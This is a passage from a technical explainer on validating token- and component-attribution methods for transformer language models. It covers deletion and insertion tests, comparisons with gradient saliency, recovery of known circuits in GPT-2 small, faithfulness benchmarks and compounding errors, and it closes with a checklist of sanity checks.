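The normalised product ranks the tokens a, b, c. Removing them in that order gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with an area of 0.32. Removing them in the opposite order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, with an area of 0.58, so the difference is 0.27. The product of the raw tables ranks b first, and its two areas are 0.43 and 0.47, a difference of only 0.03. The test would favour the normalised product. But multiplying in the wrong order gives the same ranking and the same difference of 0.27, so the test can't detect that error.

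Many papers instead report a deletion area and an insertion area. Deletion is step 3, while insertion starts with every token replaced and restores them one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. In this example, insertion gives 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which are the values from step 4 in reverse. With the same filler and the same steps, the insertion area minus the deletion area therefore equals the difference in step 5.

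#### 300 sentences in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues used this protocol to test UNPACK, their signed method that traces credit back through heads and MLPs. They used 300 sentences of 8 to 45 tokens and removed tokens by setting their embeddings to zero.

| Method | Difference between the areas | Sentences with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
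| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random ranking | −0.001 | 49% |

UNPACK's lead over Information Flow Routes is no larger than the random ranking's distance from zero, so these two methods are effectively tied. The gap between them and both versions of relevance propagation is much larger.

Chen and colleagues kept only sentences where the model's top prediction was an alphabetic word with a probability of at least 10%. Without that filter, two thirds of the predictions would have been line breaks and punctuation, which become more likely as the context disappears. They also left the beginning-of-text marker in place but excluded it from the ranking, because it is an attention sink with no causal effect. That exclusion is reasonable, but it lets a method assign most of its attribution to the marker without lowering its score. Rollout, which wasn't part of this comparison,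 would do so in a deep model with a causal mask.

They recorded probabilities instead of raw logits because removing a token can shift all the logits together, so the target's logit can move in the opposite direction to its probability.

#### Rollout and VTRACE on six benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues included rollout in their tests of VTRACE, a method that sums paths of every length between tokens. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering questions about images. They blurred image regions in up to 20 groups, from the highest-scoring to the lowest, and measured the average likelihood per token of the model's original response. The averages below cover all six benchmarks. A higher insertion area and a lower deletion area are better.

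| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.298 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.208 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.203 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.577 | 0.389 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.170 |
| FlowTracer | 0.563 | 0.397 | 0.167 |
| HETA (second-order gradients) | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.075 |
| ReAGent (random replacement of tokens) | 0.509 | 0.454 | 0.055 |

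VTRACE came first on every benchmark by both insertion and deletion. Rollout was practically level with the best of the older methods by insertion but sixth of eight by deletion, so a paper that reported only one of these measures could make it look either competitive or weak.

The gap was wider when the test also replaced the question's words with a padding token and ranked image and text together. Rollout then averaged 0.533 for insertion and 0.290 for deletion, while VTRACE averaged 0.614 and 0.182.

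An ablation gives direct evidence that composing the scores helped. When VTRACE used only direct edges, its insertion area in the combined test fell from 0.610 to 0.470, and its deletion area rose from 0.187 to 0.273. Removing either of the other two ablated components changed these figures by at most 0.013.

One of those components sets the split between image and text by masking each of them. The combined test does nearly the same thing, so this component gives VTRACE an advantage there. The advantage seems small, because without this step the insertion area was still 0.602 and the deletion area 0.200.

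The test also rescales each curve to run from 1 for the full input to 0 for the fully perturbed one. This makes texts comparable but hides how far the likelihood fell. The fall may well be small, because the written reasoning stays in place and the model can predict many of its later words from the earlier ones, even without the image.

A further correction prevents deletion curves from rising and insertion curves from falling. It can only lower the area under a deletion curve and raise the area under an insertion curve, so even a random ranking could have a positive difference between insertion and deletion areas.

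Both areas depend only on the ranking, so Yuan and colleagues also used a version that penalises any mismatch between the share of credit removed and the share of likelihood lost. VTRACE performed best on this version too.

### Scores that ignore the predicted word

Information Flow Routes nearly came first in the GPT-2 test, although its attribution scores don't depend on which word the model predicts. The deletion test can't penalise this because it uses only one target per sentence, the model's own top prediction. A method can do well just by finding the tokens that contribute most to the final state, since removing those will harm almost any confident prediction.

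Chen and colleagues ran another experiment in which the target does matter. They wrote 100 prompts with three different names and measured the percentage of all positive credit that one name received for predicting itself and for predicting one of the other names.

| Method | For predicting itself | For predicting another name |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 73.9 | 2.5 |
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | −4.3 |
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 8.7 |
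| Information Flow Routes | 7.2 | 7.2 |

CP-LRP did worst of the four in the deletion test but separates the two targets most. Information Flow Routes doesn't separate them at all. A larger gap doesn't prove that a method is more accurate because, as Chen and colleagues point out, nobody knows how much credit the name should get. But the results show that the deletion test measures something other than how well a method explains why the model chose one word over another.

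A small change to the protocol would test whether a method's attributions are specific to the predicted word. An analyst can pick two plausible next words for the same text, rank the tokens separately for each, and check whether removing the top-ranked tokens for one word lowers its probability relative to the other. A method that gives both words the same ranking can't pass for both, because the same tokens are removed each time.

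The deletion test also handles redundant tokens badly. If either of two tokens is enough for the prediction, the prediction doesn't change until both are removed. A method that correctly ranks both at the top therefore appears to have put an unimportant token first. Signed methods can also gain an advantage from step 4, where the tokens that work against the prediction are removed first, because removing them raises the probability and enlarges the area.

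### Inputs unlike the training data

A more basic objection is that a text with half of its embeddings set to zero is unlike anything in the model's training. If the probability falls, the cause may be the unusual input rather than the loss of relevant information. The rising probability of line breaks in GPT-2 is an example of how such inputs affect predictions, because with little text left, the model predicts whatever usually comes next.

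Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found that the choice of filler for removed pixels can reverse a result. They trained four image classifiers to recognise defect patterns on maps of silicon wafers. They used attention rollout for a small vision transformer and Grad-CAM, which weights a model's late feature maps by their gradients, for the other three. When they set removed pixels to zero, rollout looked far better, with a deletion area of 0.211 compared with 0.432 to 0.525 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). When they replaced the pixels with a blurred version of the image, the order of the models reversed.

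Zero was a sensible filler because these maps use it for the background, which makes the reversal more worrying. Its cause is unclear, though, because Rollout and Grad-CAM ran on different models. The result may reflect how each model reacts to blurred wafers more than how faithful the explanations are. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score applies to the combination of model, explanation method and filler.

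Another method covers the image with 4,000 random masks and records how the prediction changes. Its deletion area was about 0.1 for all four models, better than either rollout or Grad-CAM. It has an advantage in this test because both the method and the test mask pixels.

Several replies partly answer the objection. Comparing methods on the same model with the same filler removes differences between models, and a random ranking shows how much the probability falls when tokens are removed without regard to importance. But two rankings still produce different damaged texts, and one ranking's texts may be less like the model's training data. Repeating the test with a second filler takes little extra work, and a result that holds for both is more credible. Training the model on partly blanked texts would make such inputs familiar, but the test would then apply to a different model.

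The most convincing reply is to replace tokens with other real tokens. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", an analyst can change the second "Bob" to "Carol" so that the text still reads normally but no name repeats. This tests only whether the repetition matters. It also requires a suitable replacement for every prompt, which often doesn't exist.

### Agreement with gradient saliency

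Comparing a score with an established method also avoids damaged inputs. Modarressi and colleagues evaluated GlobEnc this way in 2022, using gradient saliency as the reference. Gradient saliency multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient of the correct class's score and takes the length of the result. For a BERT-base model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, they measured how well GlobEnc and a simpler score each rank-correlated with this reference. Both scores use the same kind of vector lengths, but the simpler one leaves out the residual connections and layer normalisation.

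| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc, single layer | −0.47 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| GlobEnc, composed up to that layer | −0.47 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Attention output only, single layer | −0.50 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention output only, composed up to that layer | −0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Composing the layers nearly doubled GlobEnc's agreement with saliency at the top of the network, but hardly helped the score that omits the residual connection. Multiplying matrices that each overstate the mixing of tokens evidently isn't much better than using one of them. Ordinary rollout, which uses attention weights and counts attention and the residual connection equally, had a correlation of −0.24 on the same task, and between −0.05 and 0.13 on two others where GlobEnc reached 0.78 and 0.72.

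These results don't settle whether rows should be normalised. Modarressi and colleagues' formula for composing GlobEnc multiplies the matrices without normalising the rows, and the paper doesn't compare it with a row-normalised version.

Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods can share an error. Saliency multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so a longer embedding raises a token's score. GlobEnc measures the lengths of vectors computed from the same embeddings. A token with a long embedding could therefore rank high under both methods even if the model doesn't rely on it.

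The saliency scores used as the reference may also be wrong. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to an input, while removing a token is a large change. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Matryoshka Attribution* that gradient scores can be unreliable approximations of the effects of interventions. A new method that corrected saliency's mistakes would agree with it less and so score worse on this test. If the aim is to match saliency as closely as possible, computing saliency directly is simpler.

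Disagreement between methods is more informative than agreement. If two methods rank the tokens of a text very differently, at least one of them is wrong about that text or measures something different, and an intervention can show which.

### Recovering a known circuit

For a few tasks, researchers have used interventions to find which parts of a model matter. An attribution method should find the same parts. The best-known case is the circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about Alice and Bob. Wang and colleagues identified it by path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another with the value from a different prompt and measures the effect.

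Chen and colleagues started UNPACK at particular heads of this circuit, on 100 prompts, and ranked the earlier heads that feed them.

| Receiving heads | Branch | Expected source | Median rank | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that copy a name to the output | query | heads that suppress the repeated name | 1 | 100% |
| Heads that suppress the repeated name | value | heads that detect a duplicate token | 1 | 95% |
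| Heads that suppress the repeated name | value | induction heads, which also detect the repetition | 2 | 96% |
| Induction heads | key | heads that attend to the previous token | 3 | 98% |

All the expected connections appear near the top of the rankings. This is stronger evidence than agreement with another attribution method, because the interventions rely on different assumptions. However, the evidence comes from one small model and one very closely studied task, and the rankings exclude heads in the lowest layer.

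The effect of that exclusion is clearer in a second circuit. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 32. Hanna and colleagues traced how it does this, and Chen and colleagues later checked four of their claims. Each claim is that a later component relies on a particular group of components, and the score is the rank of the group's highest-ranked member.

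When the ranking excluded the lowest layer and the embedding, all four groups had a member in the top four on the median prompt. When it included them, the best member of three of the groups dropped to around rank 10. For one claim, the best of six named heads ranked 10th of 74 components in the full ranking, which is no better than chance, since a random order would put it at about 11th on average. Without the lowest layer and the embedding, the best head ranked 2nd of 60, compared with about 9th by chance.

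### Contribution and causal effect

Components in the lowest layer rank high on nearly every prompt, whatever the task. Chen and colleagues investigated this using prompts that repeat a name and matched prompts that don't, where the model has nothing to suppress. They compared how often each head appeared among the sources of the connections above in the two sets.

In layers 2 to 6, heads from the known circuit appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often when no name was repeated, while the strongest heads outside the circuit appeared at most 19 points less often. The lowest layer changed little. One of its heads supplied 13.3% of the credit reaching the name-copying heads with a repeated name and 13.6% without one. But the credit that a duplicate-detecting head in layer 3 supplied to the suppressing heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%.

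Chen and colleagues suggest that the lowest layer acts like a bias, a fixed amount that the model adds to every prompt. Its credit accurately describes what it contributed in each run but doesn't explain what the model does differently when a name repeats.

Whether such a component has a causal effect depends on what replaces its output. Path patching substitutes the component's output from another prompt. If the two outputs are nearly the same, patching changes little and the component looks unimportant. Removing the output altogether can make the model's predictions much worse. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the embedding from the input of every later MLP in five Pythia models, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by more than 1,000 in each model. So an analyst has to decide which replacement the explanation is about before comparing a component's credit with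 its causal effect.

Matched prompts make that choice explicit, but they aren't always available. For the task with years, Chen and colleagues had no matched prompt without the task, so they couldn't separate constant contributions from those the task requires.

They used the same removal experiment to test their connection scores in general. They chose about five components in each layer, removed what each one sends to all later attention blocks or to all later MLPs, and measured the increase in perplexity. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the scores and the increase averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs, depending on the model.

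These correlations are high, but each layer supplies only about five points, and Chen and colleagues picked components whose scores were spread over the whole range, which makes them easier to rank correctly. The test also covers only single connections, which UNPACK scores before it composes anything, so the correlations provide little evidence about the accuracy of long paths.

### Keeping only the top-ranked components

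A ranking of components also allows the reverse test: keep the highest-ranked ones and switch off the rest. Arora and colleagues describe how the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does this. It replaces the output of every component outside the top $k$ with its output on a contrasting prompt, for instance one with a different correct answer. It then measures the difference $D(k)$ between the logits of the right answer and the contrasting one, and computes

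$$\text{faithfulness}(k) = \frac{D(k) - D(0)}{D(n) - D(0)},$$

where $n$ is the number of components. The value is 0 when the benchmark has replaced everything and 1 when it has replaced nothing. The final score is the area under this curve as the proportion of retained components rises to 100%.

The replacements come from an ordinary prompt, so each is a value the model produces. A mixture of values from two prompts can still be unusual, but it seems to depart less from normal operation than setting the values to zero does.

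The score has two weaknesses, both of which Arora and colleagues point out. First, a random ranking scores about 0.25. The benchmark takes no measurements between 50% and 100% of the components, so a straight line from 0 to 1 over that range encloses a quarter of the total area. Second, faithfulness can exceed 1. If the retained components reproduced the full model at every size, the score would be about 1, but the method in their paper leads the benchmark with an average of 5.6, followed by 1.95 for the next entry. The leading method's selections therefore favour the right answer several times as strongly as the full model does, presumably in part because they leave out components that work against that answer.

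That is useful for finding components that support an answer, but it isn't a faithful copy of the model. Arora and colleagues propose a second measure that counts how often the right answer stays ahead and gives more weight to small selections. If a composed attribution is meant to describe the whole computation, including suppression, its faithfulness should be close to 1, and overshooting is an error.

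### Errors that compound over layers

Attribution graphs need a further test because they describe a substitute for the model. Ameisen and colleagues ran this substitute, a replacement model with features in place of the MLPs, by itself. For their small 18-layer model, the replacement with the largest set of features predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on easier tokens is probably higher.

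Errors in this replacement model can compound, because each layer receives states that already contain the errors of the layers below, while the features were trained only on the original model's states. Suppose each of the 17 layers with features independently had a 4% chance of an error large enough to change the output. The output would then stay the same in $0.96^{17}$, or about 50%, of cases. Real errors aren't independent or all-or-nothing, but a composed attribution can similarly be wrong about a path through all the layers even when the method describes each layer quite well.

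The error nodes in a single prompt's graph keep errors from compounding, but they also guarantee that the graph's output matches the model's, so a match doesn't validate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues instead change the model's state in the direction of one feature and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Across prompts, the responses were generally consistent with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. They compare the graph to a local approximation of a curve, which becomes less accurate further from the point where it was made, so the graph is less reliable for large changes than for small ones.

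Perturbation can also test a composed matrix. An analyst can slightly change the input state of each source token in turn, such as a, and measure how much the state at c changes after 4, 8 and 16 layers. The analyst then compares these changes with the scores for c in the matrix composed up to each depth. If they match well at 4 layers but poorly at 16, the error comes from the composition rather than the scores of the first layers.

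### An order for the checks

The checks below are ordered from least to most compute. An early failure makes later results hard to interpret, so it is worth fixing before continuing.

| | Check | What a failure indicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every layer's rows sum to 1 before the multiplication | missing normalisation, or a row that clipping or a threshold has emptied |
| 2 | The copying example gives (1, 0, 0), and masked entries stay at zero | wrong multiplication order or a transposed matrix |
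| 3 | Token credits add up to the explained logit | credit lost to biases, a floor or a softmax constant, or a forgotten component |
| 4 | Composed parts match a direct score for the whole layer | a missing path, such as the residual connection, or baselines that don't match |
| 5 | Different receivers still have different rows, and the first token doesn't hold nearly all the credit | collapse of the product, often from too low a residual share |
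| 6 | The ranking changes when the explained word changes | scores that measure general importance and can't explain a choice between words |
| 7 | Removing tokens by rank beats a random order with at least two fillers | with both fillers, a poor ranking or redundant tokens; with one, a result that depends on the filler |
| 8 | Credit changes on a matched prompt without the task | constant contributions that don't explain the behaviour in question |
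| 9 | Changing a high-scoring source has the predicted effect at several depths | at every depth, poor scores or an influence on attention that the method holds fixed; only at large depths, errors that compound |
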